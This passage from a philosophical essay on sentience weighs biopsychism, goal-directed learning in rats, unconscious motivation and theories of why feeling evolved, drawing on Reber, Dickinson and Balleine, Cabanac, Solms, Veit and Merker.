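Another proposal is that feeling arises from the electrical excitability of neurons. But bacteria, paramecia and plant cells are electrically excitable too. Brains differ because their many connected neurons can produce large, coordinated electrical patterns, which change as a person falls asleep or wakes up. This shows that such patterns matter to consciousness in creatures with brains, but not whether something simpler could be enough in beings without them.

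The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that sentience comes in degrees, so it is hard for him to say why it wouldn't extend, in fainter forms, all the way down to bacteria. In *Metazoa* (2020) he still rejects biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, because when he looks at what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that he has no difficulty seeing feeling there, and recalls how Margulis's films of microbes changed the way he looked at life. Both are reporting impressions, which shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't share them.

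Thompson concludes that neither biopsychism nor zoopsychism has been established. The dispute has the same circularity problem as the one over roundworms, because testing a theory of consciousness requires already knowing which organisms feel. Ginsburg and Jablonka object that biopsychists treat sentience in cells as an axiom. Thompson replies that an assumption can be worth making if it leads to new models and experiments.

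He is right that neither view has been proved, but that doesn't make them equally likely. Self-maintenance is about as probable in a cell that feels nothing as in one that feels, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change our estimate of how likely bacteria are to feel. Crabs and octopuses maintain themselves too, but they also show several markers of sentience that bacteria lack. We can therefore be more confident that octopuses are sentient than that bacteria are, without claiming to know where sentience stops. For research to support biopsychism, the view has to explain something that its rivals can't.

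### The cellular theory of consciousness

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the botanist František Baluška think that keeping itself alive can show that an organism feels. They argue that cells behave too flexibly to lack feeling. Without feeling, they say, behaviour could only be fixed and reflex-like, and the first organisms would not have coped with a changing environment. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) conclude that all living organisms, and nothing else, are conscious. On this "cellular basis of consciousness" (CBC) theory, bacteria have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which Reber, Baluška and Miller (2022) call "feelings as states of preference" in *All living organisms are sentient*.

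The chemical tags on *E. coli*'s receptors already account for how often it tumbles while searching for food. Adding that it enjoys the sugar doesn't change how often we predict it will tumble. In *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, Woodruff also concludes from the genetics of this system that sentience explains nothing in it.

Flexibility doesn't require feeling either. Mallatt and colleagues object that the theory allows only robotic or conscious behaviour, and so leaves out how much a cell's physiology can adjust without consciousness. The tagging system is a simple example, since it lets a bacterium respond differently to the same concentration depending on what it has just encountered.

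Reber and colleagues say that bacteria anticipate events and learn associations. In *Cell consciousness*, a published dissent, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) find no convincing evidence of associative learning in bacteria. When two conditions such as temperature and oxygen often change together, natural selection can favour bacteria that react to one by preparing for the other. The lineage acquires the association over many generations, without any individual bacterium learning it. Robinson and colleagues add that chance differences in protein amounts can explain why genetically similar cells behave differently.

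As with the phage's switch, a molecular explanation of a bacterium's choices doesn't rule out feeling, so the dissenters go too far when they say that a few reactions explain those choices so fully that they leave "no place for consciousness". But the explanation does remove the main reason for believing that bacteria feel, which was that feeling seemed necessary to explain their behaviour. Our belief in human pain doesn't depend on that reason, because people feel their own pain and can then look for signs of it in creatures like themselves. Bacteria might still feel something, but their swimming gives us no reason to think so.

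Reber and colleagues also find it "simply inconceivable" that learning, memory, navigation and cooperation evolved from mindless genetic mechanisms, because each would have had to evolve separately. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that they know of no theory of the origin of life in which this happens, since such theories describe chemical systems combining and evolving together. It is also unclear how sentience would help, because a cell that felt hungry would still need receptors to detect food, some chemical record of the recent past, and a way of changing direction.

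Reber and colleagues also make a more interesting evolutionary argument. They ask how feeling could have first appeared in some group of animals if their ancestors were "dumb as rocks", a problem they call the emergentist's dilemma. Mallatt and Feinberg, in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, answer that evolution often produces new features, and that consciousness could be one. Reber and colleagues themselves mention flight, but say that its precursors go back to ancient microbes. Even if that is true, those microbes couldn't fly, and sensing in bacteria could likewise be a precursor of feeling without being felt.

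Reber and colleagues admit that they face a version of the same problem, because they have to explain how the first sentient cell came from chemicals that felt nothing. *Sentience and Consciousness in Single Cells* (2019), an earlier paper by Baluška and Reber, dates subjective awareness to the very start of life. Its candidates for the physical basis of feeling include electrically excitable membranes and the cell's internal skeleton. These help explain how a cell detects things but, as Thompson says, not why detecting them should feel like anything. Biopsychism therefore places the origin of feeling earlier without making it easier to explain. Reber and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has explained why the activity of neurons should feel like anything either.

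### What happens when cells form a body

If every cell feels, a person is one feeling being made of trillions of others. Reber and Baluška think the cells keep their own sentience while contributing to the person's. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's description of hearing the sea, in which each wave adds to the roar and affects the listener, who can't pick out any single wave.

The dissenters cite the objection that the brain could not do so much unconsciously if each nerve cell were conscious. This doesn't follow, since a cell might feel something that the person doesn't. But it does raise a question that Jablonka and Ginsburg press about anaesthesia. An anaesthetised animal and its cells are still alive, yet the animal seems to feel nothing.

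Biopsychists, who hold that all organisms are sentient, can say that an anaesthetised animal feels nothing but keeps its capacity to feel, as a French speaker keeps the capacity to speak French while asleep. This defends their claim, because sentience is a capacity. But the anaesthetised animal is still maintaining itself, so self-maintenance alone isn't enough to produce feeling. Feeling must also require something that the anaesthetised animal lacks and that a bacterium may never have had.

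Reber and colleagues deliberately treat "sentience", "cognition" and similar terms as loose synonyms, which they think avoids pointless disputes over definitions. Robinson and colleagues also object to this, because it automatically turns any evidence that a cell processes information into evidence that it feels. Reber and colleagues even say that cells in a body must "know that others know". Robinson and colleagues reply that experiments support an understanding of other minds only in people, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows, and ask how a cell could do what most large-brained mammals can't.

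In *The sensual cell* (2024), Reber's group proposes that feelings often drive what single cells do. The group says its earlier work implied this assumption without exploring it. This is the assumption their critics wanted them to defend, but the paper was published two days after the dissent, presumably too soon to be a reply.

### "Only living things feel" is a different claim

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also links consciousness to life, though he is not a biopsychist. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He calls this a form of biological naturalism and uses it to question whether computation alone could make a machine conscious.

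Seth's view makes life necessary for felt experience, whereas biopsychists consider it sufficient. His view implies that a stone feels nothing, but it leaves open whether an oak does, because there might be other requirements that only some animals meet. Reber and colleagues hold that life is both necessary and sufficient. In Haeckel's panpsychism, all living things feel, but they are not the only things that do.

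So evidence for Seth's view isn't evidence for biopsychism. If someone proved that no computer program could feel pain, we would have one fewer candidate for sentience but almost no new reason to think that bacteria are sentient.

It also isn't clear which systems a requirement to be alive would rule out. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical discussion of the article, reports that Seth is open to conscious artificial systems if they are "in some relevant sense alive". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have the properties that matter, those properties would explain feeling, and being alive would only be the usual way of having them. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems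 and Beyond*, go further and suggest that many kinds of material, living or not, could support sentience. They admit, though, that the same outward behaviour could in principle occur without feeling.

Either claim can also be made true by definition. Jablonka and Ginsburg describe an influential Buddhist school, the Abhidharma, which holds that only sentient beings are alive. Its followers don't regard plants as sentient, so they conclude that plants aren't alive. All living things feel under this definition, but that doesn't help us find out which organisms feel.

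## Does acting on a goal of one's own require feeling?

Bacteria can maintain themselves, and so have minimal agency, whether or not they feel anything. Goal-directed action requires more, because the animal has to value the outcome it is working for, and perhaps nothing can value an outcome without feeling. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine came to a similar view about rats, and some philosophers think any real agency requires feeling.

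### The lever and the spoiled food

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing produces it, or pressing may have become an automatic response to the lever. Watching the rat doesn't tell us which explanation is right. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between them by changing the value of the food after the rats had learned to press.

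Adams and Dickinson let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats the food, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

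The lever produced no food during the test. If it had still produced the spoiled food, even a rat acting from habit could have learned to stop pressing. Without food, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately to stop pressing: that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. Illness alone hadn't put the rats off pressing, since the comparison group had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about equally strong.

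If a rat presses a lever as much as ever for food it would now refuse, it is acting from habit, like the woman who still walks to the coffee machine when coffee revolts her. Habits tend to take over after long training or when working harder brings little extra reward.

Rats can also keep track of which action produces which food. *Animal emotion* (Paul and Mendl, 2018) describes an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When one of the foods became unattractive, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had produced it.

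In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed a strict rule based on such experiments. Under this rule, we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if there is experimental evidence that the action depends on both a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. Researchers test for the desire by spoiling the food, and for the belief by changing what the action leads to.

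Pigeons can do badly on the test for belief. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal because food followed it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It eventually stopped pecking, so the food returned, which started it pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If it had understood that pecking lost it the food, getting food by not pecking should have encouraged it to keep still.

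A pigeon that pecks at signs of food usually gets fed, so its behaviour looks sensible. Heyes and Dickinson argue that natural selection can make behaviour look rational in the conditions an animal evolved in, even if the animal isn't reasoning. Only unusual conditions, such as food that disappears when the animal approaches it, reveal whether the individual knows what it is doing.

### Why the rat has to taste the food again

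The test for desire can also mislead researchers. Suppose a rat has learned to work for sugar solution while hungry and is now thirsty instead. The solution would relieve its thirst, but the rat won't work harder for it unless it has previously drunk the solution while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that desire had nothing to do with the rat's behaviour.

Dickinson and Balleine call this kind of discovery incentive learning. In one set of experiments, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill from an injection. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since their illness. If the illness had taught them that sugar predicts sickness,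 they should have pressed less even without another taste. On the researchers' account, the illness changed how the rats would react to sugar, but this change could affect their pressing only after they had tasted the sugar and reacted to it.

Something similar could happen to a person who tries pistachio ice cream for the first time and is violently sick that night. A week later he sets off for the same shop, looking forward to the ice cream, and feels revolted at the first lick. After that he stays away.

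The effect extends beyond illness. In experiments Balleine published in 1992, rats that had learned to press for a new food while well fed didn't press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had eaten the pellets while less hungry. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list comparable findings for drugs, warmth and sex.

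Robert Rescorla got a conflicting result: his rats cut back on the action that had earned a spoiled food even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might come from the equipment. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel. Perhaps the last action before a reward responds directly to a change in the reward's value, while earlier actions change only after the rat tastes the food again.

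To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half received the injection right after earning the sugar, and half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the last action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it reduced the first action but did not affect the last.

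So the rat seems to have two processes at work. One changes its behaviour close to the food without any new experience of the food, and the other changes what it does earlier to obtain the food, but only after tasting it. Dickinson and Balleine's argument about feeling concerns the second process.

### Does the taste have to feel like anything?

Paul and Mendl's Hedonic Interface Theory treats consciously felt emotion as a link between two brain systems. The older system reacts directly to hunger, thirst and sickness. The other, which evolved later, stores knowledge such as "the lever produces sugar" but isn't directly connected to the body's needs. When the rat tastes the sugar and feels disgust, the feeling gives the sugar a new value, which the newer system can then use to choose actions.

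This would explain why tasting is necessary, which is otherwise puzzling. It also fits what people report. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, notes that when people have eaten their fill of one food, they rate its pleasantness as zero and lose the motivation to get more of it, though they usually still want other foods.

But the experiments on rats show only that something during tasting changes the value of the goal. It could be an unfelt reaction, as long as contact with the food triggers it and it leaves a record for later use. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* proposes a computer model in which two brain regions, the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex, reactivate representations of the foods that actions lead to. If a simulated rat based on this model stopped pressing a simulated lever, we wouldn't conclude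 that it felt disgusted. Paul and Mendl describe the link to conscious experience as speculation, and that seems right.

Some computer programs suggest that goal-directed control doesn't always require feeling. Dung discusses "model-based" reinforcement learning systems, which represent how their actions change the situation and, separately, how valuable each situation is. If a programmer lowered the value of one outcome, such a system could change its choices immediately, without trying the outcome again. It would pass the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. Few people believe that a simple program of this kind feels anything, and if it doesn't, goal-directed control is possible without feeling.

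The program also suggests that rats need to taste again because of how their brains are organised, not because having a goal requires it. Dickinson and Balleine could accept this and still be right about rats. In rats, feeling may have evolved to do a job that a programmer can do with a number. If so, the rat's failure to adjust before tasting again would be better evidence of feeling than a quicker adjustment.

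If they are right, goal-directed action would be a useful marker of sentience in animals whose brains work like a rat's, but nobody knows how many do. In 2018 Paul and Mendl reported that no one had yet replicated the revaluation experiments in any other species, though they thought many mammals and birds were probably capable of goal-directed learning.

### Wanting without liking

Hedonic Interface Theory connects what an animal pursues with what it enjoys. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) treat these as separate parts of reward, along with learning. They put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, which researchers can often see in a rat's face and tongue when it tastes something sweet. "Wanting" is the motivation that a reward, or a cue for it, triggers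 in the animal. The two usually go together, but someone with an addiction may "want" a drug more and more without "liking" it any more than before.

In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned to associate a small metal stick with a squirt of horribly salty water in the mouth. The experimenters then gave them drugs that produce an intense need for salt. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes how the rats went straight to the stick and gnawed at it, although no salt water came this time. They "wanted" the salt before they had ever enjoyed it.

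Burton and Balleine's review suggests why this may only seem to contradict the finding that rats have to taste a food again before its new value affects what they do. Approaching a cue for food is a conditioned response, which changes directly with the body's needs. Pressing a lever to get food is a goal-directed action, and the animal has to update its value through experience. The rats gnawing the stick were responding to a cue, so they don't show that an animal can pursue a goal without having felt its value.

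Brain studies also suggest that "wanting" and valuing a goal are different. Berridge and his colleagues link "wanting" to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* reports an experiment in which rats pressed two levers for different rewards, and the experimenters then devalued one of the rewards. Suppressing the rats' dopamine neurons did not significantly change how strongly they favoured the lever for the other reward. We therefore can't assume that what is true of "wanting" is also true of goal-directed action.

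Wanting something without getting pleasure from it can still involve feeling. A person who craves a cigarette that she won't enjoy may find the craving itself very unpleasant. The idea that "liking" can be unfelt is a stronger objection to Dickinson and Balleine's inference. If a rat can have an unfelt pleasure reaction to sugar, that reaction might set the sugar's value as a goal.

### Unseen faces and unseen coins

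Unlike rats, people can say what they noticed, so researchers have looked for unconscious motivation in people. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces very briefly and hid each one behind a neutral face. Thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt.

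In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), Pessiglione and colleagues showed people a picture of a pound or a penny at the start of each trial, then had them squeeze a handle. The harder they squeezed, the more of that coin's value they kept. People squeezed harder for the pound, even in some trials where the picture appeared too briefly for them to report which coin it showed.

Both results depend on the participants having been unaware of the pictures, which is difficult to establish. Someone who glimpses a face but isn't sure may say that they saw nothing. Researchers can ask people to guess instead, but a short guessing test easily misses weak awareness. Suppose a participant sees just enough to choose the right coin out of two 60 per cent of the time. In a test of twenty guesses, she would need at least fifteen right to beat chance by the usual statistical standard. She would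 fall short about seven times in eight, and researchers would then wrongly describe her as unaware.

Excluding everyone who does well on the guessing test doesn't solve this, because some of those who remain saw the pictures but guessed unluckily. Similarly, mood questionnaires may miss a small, brief change of feeling. Findings in the wider field also warrant caution, because several well-known experiments in which unnoticed cues seemed to change people's behaviour gave no such result when other laboratories repeated them with larger groups.

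Even if both findings are correct, they suggest only that something we haven't noticed can influence how hard we try. They are much weaker evidence about whether a being that never felt anything could have goals at all. The participants knew that they were having a drink or squeezing for money, and the thirsty ones presumably felt thirsty. The hidden pictures affected how vigorously people pursued a goal they already had.

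### Feeling like it

Some philosophers would deny that a being that feels nothing could be an agent, whatever it could do. In *Feeling vs. Moving*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad responds to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who he says requires agency as well as sentience for moral consideration. Harnad doesn't think agency is a separate requirement. To do something deliberately, he says, is to do it because you feel like it, rather than because something pushed you. A thing that feels nothing can't feel like doing anything, so sentience, by which he means felt experience of any kind, is "a necessary condition for agency". In his view, people who interpret thermostats, microbes or plants as agents are right only if those things feel.

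In ordinary speech, "I felt like it" often just means "I wanted to", so Harnad needs a reason to think that all wanting is felt. He makes this harder by saying elsewhere that nobody knows what feeling contributes to what organisms do, since natural selection depends only on whether their behavior helps them survive and reproduce. He therefore allows that acting deliberately may only be a matter of feeling as if you are acting because you feel like it. But then the feeling might accompany the action without helping to cause it. If another being did the same thing through the same process but without the feeling, it would be hard to say what else its action lacked.

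In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward starts from the difference between an animal doing something and something merely happening in its body. On her account, an agent can move its body, has some kind of subjectivity, and has at least simple states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It also settles what its body will do, meaning the matter remains open until it acts. When a doctor taps your knee, your leg moves, but you haven't settled whether it will.

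Any account of agency should respect the real distinction between a knee jerk and a kick, but it's less clear that feeling makes the difference. A kick involves much more of the person, including what they know and what they are trying to achieve. We could explain why the kick belongs to the whole person by describing how these are connected, without yet saying whether any of them is felt. Steward would probably object that, without a subject, we have described a complicated process in which nobody does anything. That intuition is powerful, but the devaluation experiments neither support nor undermine it.

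### "Felt" or "merely mechanical"

Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum also link agency to sentience, because both base moral claims on animals' pursuit of their own good and want to limit those claims to animals that feel. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) examines how they make this link.

Korsgaard defines an animal as a being that represents its surroundings through its senses and acts in light of what it represents. She thinks we have duties to the beings that perceive the world as pleasant or painful and act accordingly. But she allows that an animal's action may differ only in degree from a plant's growth towards light, which would make plants agents "in a very elementary sense". Godfrey-Smith thinks plants pass her test for agency, but he doubts that they are sentient.

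Nussbaum is firmer about excluding plants. In earlier lectures she added sentience as a further requirement because she thought utilitarians were right about its importance. In *Justice for Animals* (2023) she argues that sentience is part of what makes striving significant. The creatures she has in mind feel attraction to what they see as good and aversion to what they see as bad, so they are not automata that "just mechanically jump away from harm or move toward food".

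Godfrey-Smith replies that this is something like a false dichotomy. An evening primrose sweetens its nectar when the sound of a bee makes it vibrate. The plant is tracking its surroundings and responding in a way that serves its own good. He doubts that it feels anything, but he argues that any sense in which its response is mechanical applies to us as well.

Showing that a response isn't mechanical doesn't show that it is felt, whether "mechanical" means rigid or produced by physical parts. If it means rigid, unfelt behaviour needn't be mechanical, because flexibility doesn't require feeling. Some rigid behaviour, such as a sneeze, is also felt. If it means produced by physical parts, human action is mechanical too.

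Godfrey-Smith concludes that agency "runs deeper" than sentience, meaning that some organisms pursue their own good without feeling. His conclusion relies on his view that feeling depends partly on special features of nervous systems. A biopsychist could answer that any organism with a good of its own to pursue already has what it needs to feel. Godfrey-Smith admits that this disagreement would be hard to settle. He also offers a weaker claim, which he credits to the philosopher Nicolas Delon, that in some cases the argument for agency is much stronger than the argument for sentience. This weaker claim seems secure, since we have good evidence that primroses respond to bees and very little that they feel.

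Even the stronger claim wouldn't refute Dickinson and Balleine's argument. Primroses have minimal agency, and nobody has shown that they learn what their responses lead to. Godfrey-Smith thinks the more complex ways of pursuing a good may always involve sentience, because animals do this with nervous systems. So he could hold that agency doesn't require feeling and still agree with Dickinson and Balleine about rats.

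### Which disagreements are about the word

Harnad and Godfrey-Smith both think that plants detect and respond to things around them, probably without feeling. They disagree about whether to call this agency. Studying primroses more closely wouldn't settle the disagreement, because neither of them has misunderstood what the flower does.

Some ways of defining agency are still better than others. Dung defines it without mentioning consciousness, partly because consciousness is notoriously hard to study. If agency required consciousness by definition, we would be just as unsure which beings are agents as which are conscious. He also wants the concept to explain differences between animals, or between machines, that don't just match differences in consciousness. Another advantage of his definition is that it leaves open whether agency requires feeling, whereas Harnad's makes the answer yes before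 we have studied any animals.

Harnad could fairly say that his definition of "agency" is closer to what people ordinarily mean by doing something on purpose. But we can avoid the word and ask whether a being could perform goal-directed actions without feeling anything. Dung considers it an empirical question whether the laws of nature allow a similar case, a being with full agency and no consciousness. Simple programs already suggest that the basic form of goal-directed control is possible without feeling, though they don't show that animals achieve it in the same way.

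The factual dispute about animals is over what happens when the rat tastes the sugar again, and experiments on people could help. Researchers could give volunteers a new drink, pair it with nausea to make it unpleasant, and then let them taste it again in amounts too small for them to notice any change in how it felt. If the volunteers then worked less for the drink in a test where they received none, an unfelt reaction would seem to be enough to change the value of a goal. If they worked less only when they had noticed that the drink had become unpleasant, Dickinson and Balleine's theory would look more likely. The experimenters would need a much better test of awareness than twenty guesses.

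## Did feeling evolve to guide choice?

Dickinson and Balleine think a rat has to taste spoiled sugar and dislike it before it stops working to get more. If they are right, perhaps feeling evolved because it helps animals choose. Several theories of the origin of feeling start from this idea, but they disagree about what makes choosing difficult, and so about what feeling contributes and which animals have it.

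### Pleasure as a common currency

An animal that is cold and hungry often can't warm up and eat at the same time, so it has to compare the two needs. In *Pleasure: the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals make this comparison in terms of pleasure.

His theory begins with the fact that how pleasant something feels depends on the state of the body. Warmth on the skin is pleasant to someone who is chilled and unpleasant to someone who is overheated, and either feeling fades as their temperature returns to normal. Pleasure therefore guides people towards what their body needs, even if they don't know their temperature.

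When needs conflict, Cabanac thinks that pleasures and displeasures add up. Suppose one action would raise a person's pleasure from *a* to *A*, but she can only do it along with another that lowers her pleasure from *B* to *b*. She will do both if

*A* + *b* > *a* + *B*

For example, if dinner would take her from 0 to 8 and the freezing walk to the restaurant would take her from 0 to −3, she goes, because the sum, 5, is more than 0.

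In one experiment, Cabanac tested this by having people in swimsuits walk on a treadmill at 3 km an hour, on slopes of up to 24 per cent and at temperatures between 5 and 25 °C. They rated the exercise and the temperature separately. Later, when they could set the slope or the temperature themselves, they chose combinations where the two ratings added up to a good total, such as a steep slope in a cold room.

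In another experiment, twelve people played a video game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes. In a separate session, they rated how the temperature felt as a room cooled from 25 °C to 7 °C. Finally, they played the game while the room cooled, and could leave whenever they wanted. On Cabanac's theory, each person should leave when the unpleasantness of the cold cancels out the pleasure of the game. The leaving times he predicted from the ratings ranged from five minutes to over an hour, and their correlation with the actual times was 0.977, where 1 would be perfect.

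People typically stayed about five minutes longer than predicted. In his paper, Cabanac attributes the delay to the time they needed to decide, since when displeasure equalled pleasure they had no more reason to leave than to stay. In Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004), he omits this delay and describes them as stopping as soon as the displeasure just outweighed the pleasure.

These predictions are impressive for such a simple theory, but they don't show that pleasure caused the choice. A car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop without causing it to stop, because the amount of fuel determines both the reading and when the car stops. Similarly, an unfelt process in the brain might evaluate the game and the cold, and produce both the ratings and the decision to leave. Cabanac checked some physical alternatives and found that heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature didn't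 predict when people left, but he had no measure of how their brains valued the two experiences.

### From people to rats and lizards

Cabanac extends the theory to animals. He and Johnson trained rats to eat for two hours a day in a warm shelter with plenty of ordinary food. Once a week, tastier food was available 16 metres away, at the end of a maze that the experimenters cooled to −15 °C with moving air. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back. They ate up to half of their day's food in the cold, although some got frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food was less tasty, they went only once or twice and didn't stay as long.

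*Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation (1998)* describes a similar test for young green iguanas. The lizards could stay in a warm refuge with standard food or go into the cold for lettuce, which they found more appealing. Since there is food in the refuge, a lizard that leaves for lettuce isn't doing it to avoid starving, which suggests it likes the lettuce enough to put up with the cold.

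But animals, unlike people, can't rate their pleasure. Cabanac measures it by what they choose, so their choices can't also be evidence that pleasure explains what they choose. The rats did trade warmth for taste, but to conclude that they felt pleasure and weighed it against discomfort, we have to assume that they make trade-offs the way people do.

In 2009 Cabanac and two colleagues argued that consciousness first appeared in the common ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals, which would exclude fish and amphibians. This is hard to reconcile with treating trade-offs as evidence of feeling, because hermit crabs also make them and bumblebees may too. Either those animals also feel pleasure, or animals can make trade-offs using something other than pleasure.

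Researchers have proposed many quantities as the common currency, including pleasure and pain, as Spurrett (2014) notes in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*. Some choices don't need a currency at all. A nurse with a rule to treat blocked airways before broken bones can decide whom to see first without calculating how bad each injury is. A fixed ranking like this wouldn't explain why the rats made fewer trips for less tasty food, but an unfelt quantity in the brain could.

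Cabanac told Salon that pleasure settles "any, and I mean any, decision". Addiction is a problem for this claim because people with addictions can want something without liking it. He could answer that they want relief from craving, and that relief counts as pleasure. That may often be true, but if the theory assumes that whatever a person chose must have promised them the most pleasure, no choice could count against it. The video-game experiment avoids this problem because Cabanac collected the ratings before people chose.

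### When automatic responses fail

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms agrees that feelings tell an animal what it needs, but he doubts that needs can be added together on one scale. Eating won't save someone who is dying of thirst, however hungry they are. An animal must therefore keep its needs separate, which would explain why thirst and hunger feel different. Solms disagrees with Cabanac less than he seems to. An animal can compare two needs on one scale even if meeting one does nothing for the other, just as we can buy bread and shoes with the same money although neither can replace the other.

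In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms proposes that we feel a need when our automatic responses can't meet it. A person in a well-ventilated room breathes without noticing. If the room fills with smoke, breathing faster only makes things worse, and she has no reflex for choosing which door to try. She feels desperate for air. The feeling gets better or worse depending on what she does, so she can tell whether her actions are working even if she has never been in a fire before.

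Solms's theory is about sentience in the narrow sense, because he thinks good and bad feelings are the most basic kind of experience. He locates their source in the brainstem, which all vertebrates have. He doesn't think every system that regulates itself feels something, so in his view bacteria can keep themselves alive without feeling.

Solms's theory explains well why we notice our breathing mostly when something goes wrong. It is less clear why dealing with something new should require feeling. The immune system can make antibodies against molecules that neither the person nor their ancestors ever encountered. It produces a huge variety of cells and multiplies the ones that happen to bind to the new molecule, and the person feels none of this selection. Solms could reply that the immune system doesn't have to decide what the whole person should do next. That distinction is fair, but it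 makes feeling depend mainly on the whole person's need to choose, and it doesn't explain why choosing has to be felt.

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Walter Veit argues that feeling evolved to help animals divide their time and energy between growing, surviving and reproducing over a lifetime, once these trade-offs became complex enough. For example, a small fish that feeds in open water grows faster but is more likely to be eaten. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on its size, its energy reserves, the season and how soon it could breed. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings would let the fish take all these factors into account without calculating how many offspring each option would leave it. Veit connects the evolution of feeling with the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, when many animals with more complicated bodies and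 behaviour appeared.

Every organism faces such trade-offs, including bacteria and oaks, so the theory depends on how much complexity is enough. An oak's trade-offs seem complex too, since it has to divide its resources between roots, leaves, defences and acorns for hundreds of years. Veit can reply that an oak doesn't have to choose between many possible movements from second to second, but then the number of trade-offs can't be the whole explanation. In *Animal consciousness*, Veit (2025) still treats insects, slugs, snails and perhaps worms as open cases, and expects further research to allow educated guesses about them within a few decades.

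### One model for one body

Pleasure can help an animal rank its options only if the animal also knows what they are. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argues that felt experience in general, including sights and sounds as well as pleasure and pain, comes from this need to combine knowledge of the options with a way of ranking them.

When an animal moves, it changes what it senses, a problem that plants mostly avoid. An earthworm pulls back when something touches it, but crawling also causes touches, and if the worm reacted to all of them it would never get anywhere. It has to discount the touches it causes itself. An animal with eyes has a harder task, because the whole scene shifts whenever it turns its head.

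Merker thinks that vertebrates solve this problem in the upper brainstem, including the midbrain. Structures there combine information about where things are, what the body is doing and what the animal needs into one model, which the brain uses to select a single next action. For example, a thirsty deer that sees a wolf beside a stream can't approach the water and flee the wolf at the same time, so its brain has to select one. In Merker's view, to have experience is to be the subject of such a model.

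He supports this with evidence that rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still play, groom, mate and defend themselves. This is good evidence that structures below the cortex can organise the behaviour of a whole animal. It is harder to tell whether those rats feel anything, because their behaviour could be coherent even if they felt nothing.

Barron and Klein (2016) extended the theory to insects. An insect has no midbrain, but they argue that parts of its brain do the same job, combining information about the insect's surroundings, its own position and movement, and its needs. They point out that a hungry ant or bee can travel to a place where it found food before, while a hungry roundworm moves around more and responds to whatever it senses nearby. They therefore think that insects probably have experiences and that roundworms, jellyfish and plants don't. Like Merker, they mean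 basic felt experience, without awareness of oneself as having it.

This gives a more principled reason for distinguishing bees from roundworms than a neuron count or a trade-off experiment does. But a robot vacuum cleaner can keep a map of a flat, track its own position on it, detect a low battery and choose to return to its dock. It also corrects for its own movement, so that it doesn't register the furniture as moving when it turns. Few people think that it feels anything. Barron and Klein could reply that an insect's model is much richer, or that it matters how a brain produces the model. Either reply may be right, but either would mean that a single model that guides the next action isn't enough for feeling.

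The theory also fits best when an animal has only one centre of control. Veit takes seriously the possibility that an octopus's arms have their own experiences. Each arm has more neurons than a bee's brain. Separate experiences in the arms would be surprising if feeling evolved to settle what a whole body does next, unless each arm has enough choices of its own to make.

### A point of view and a nervous system

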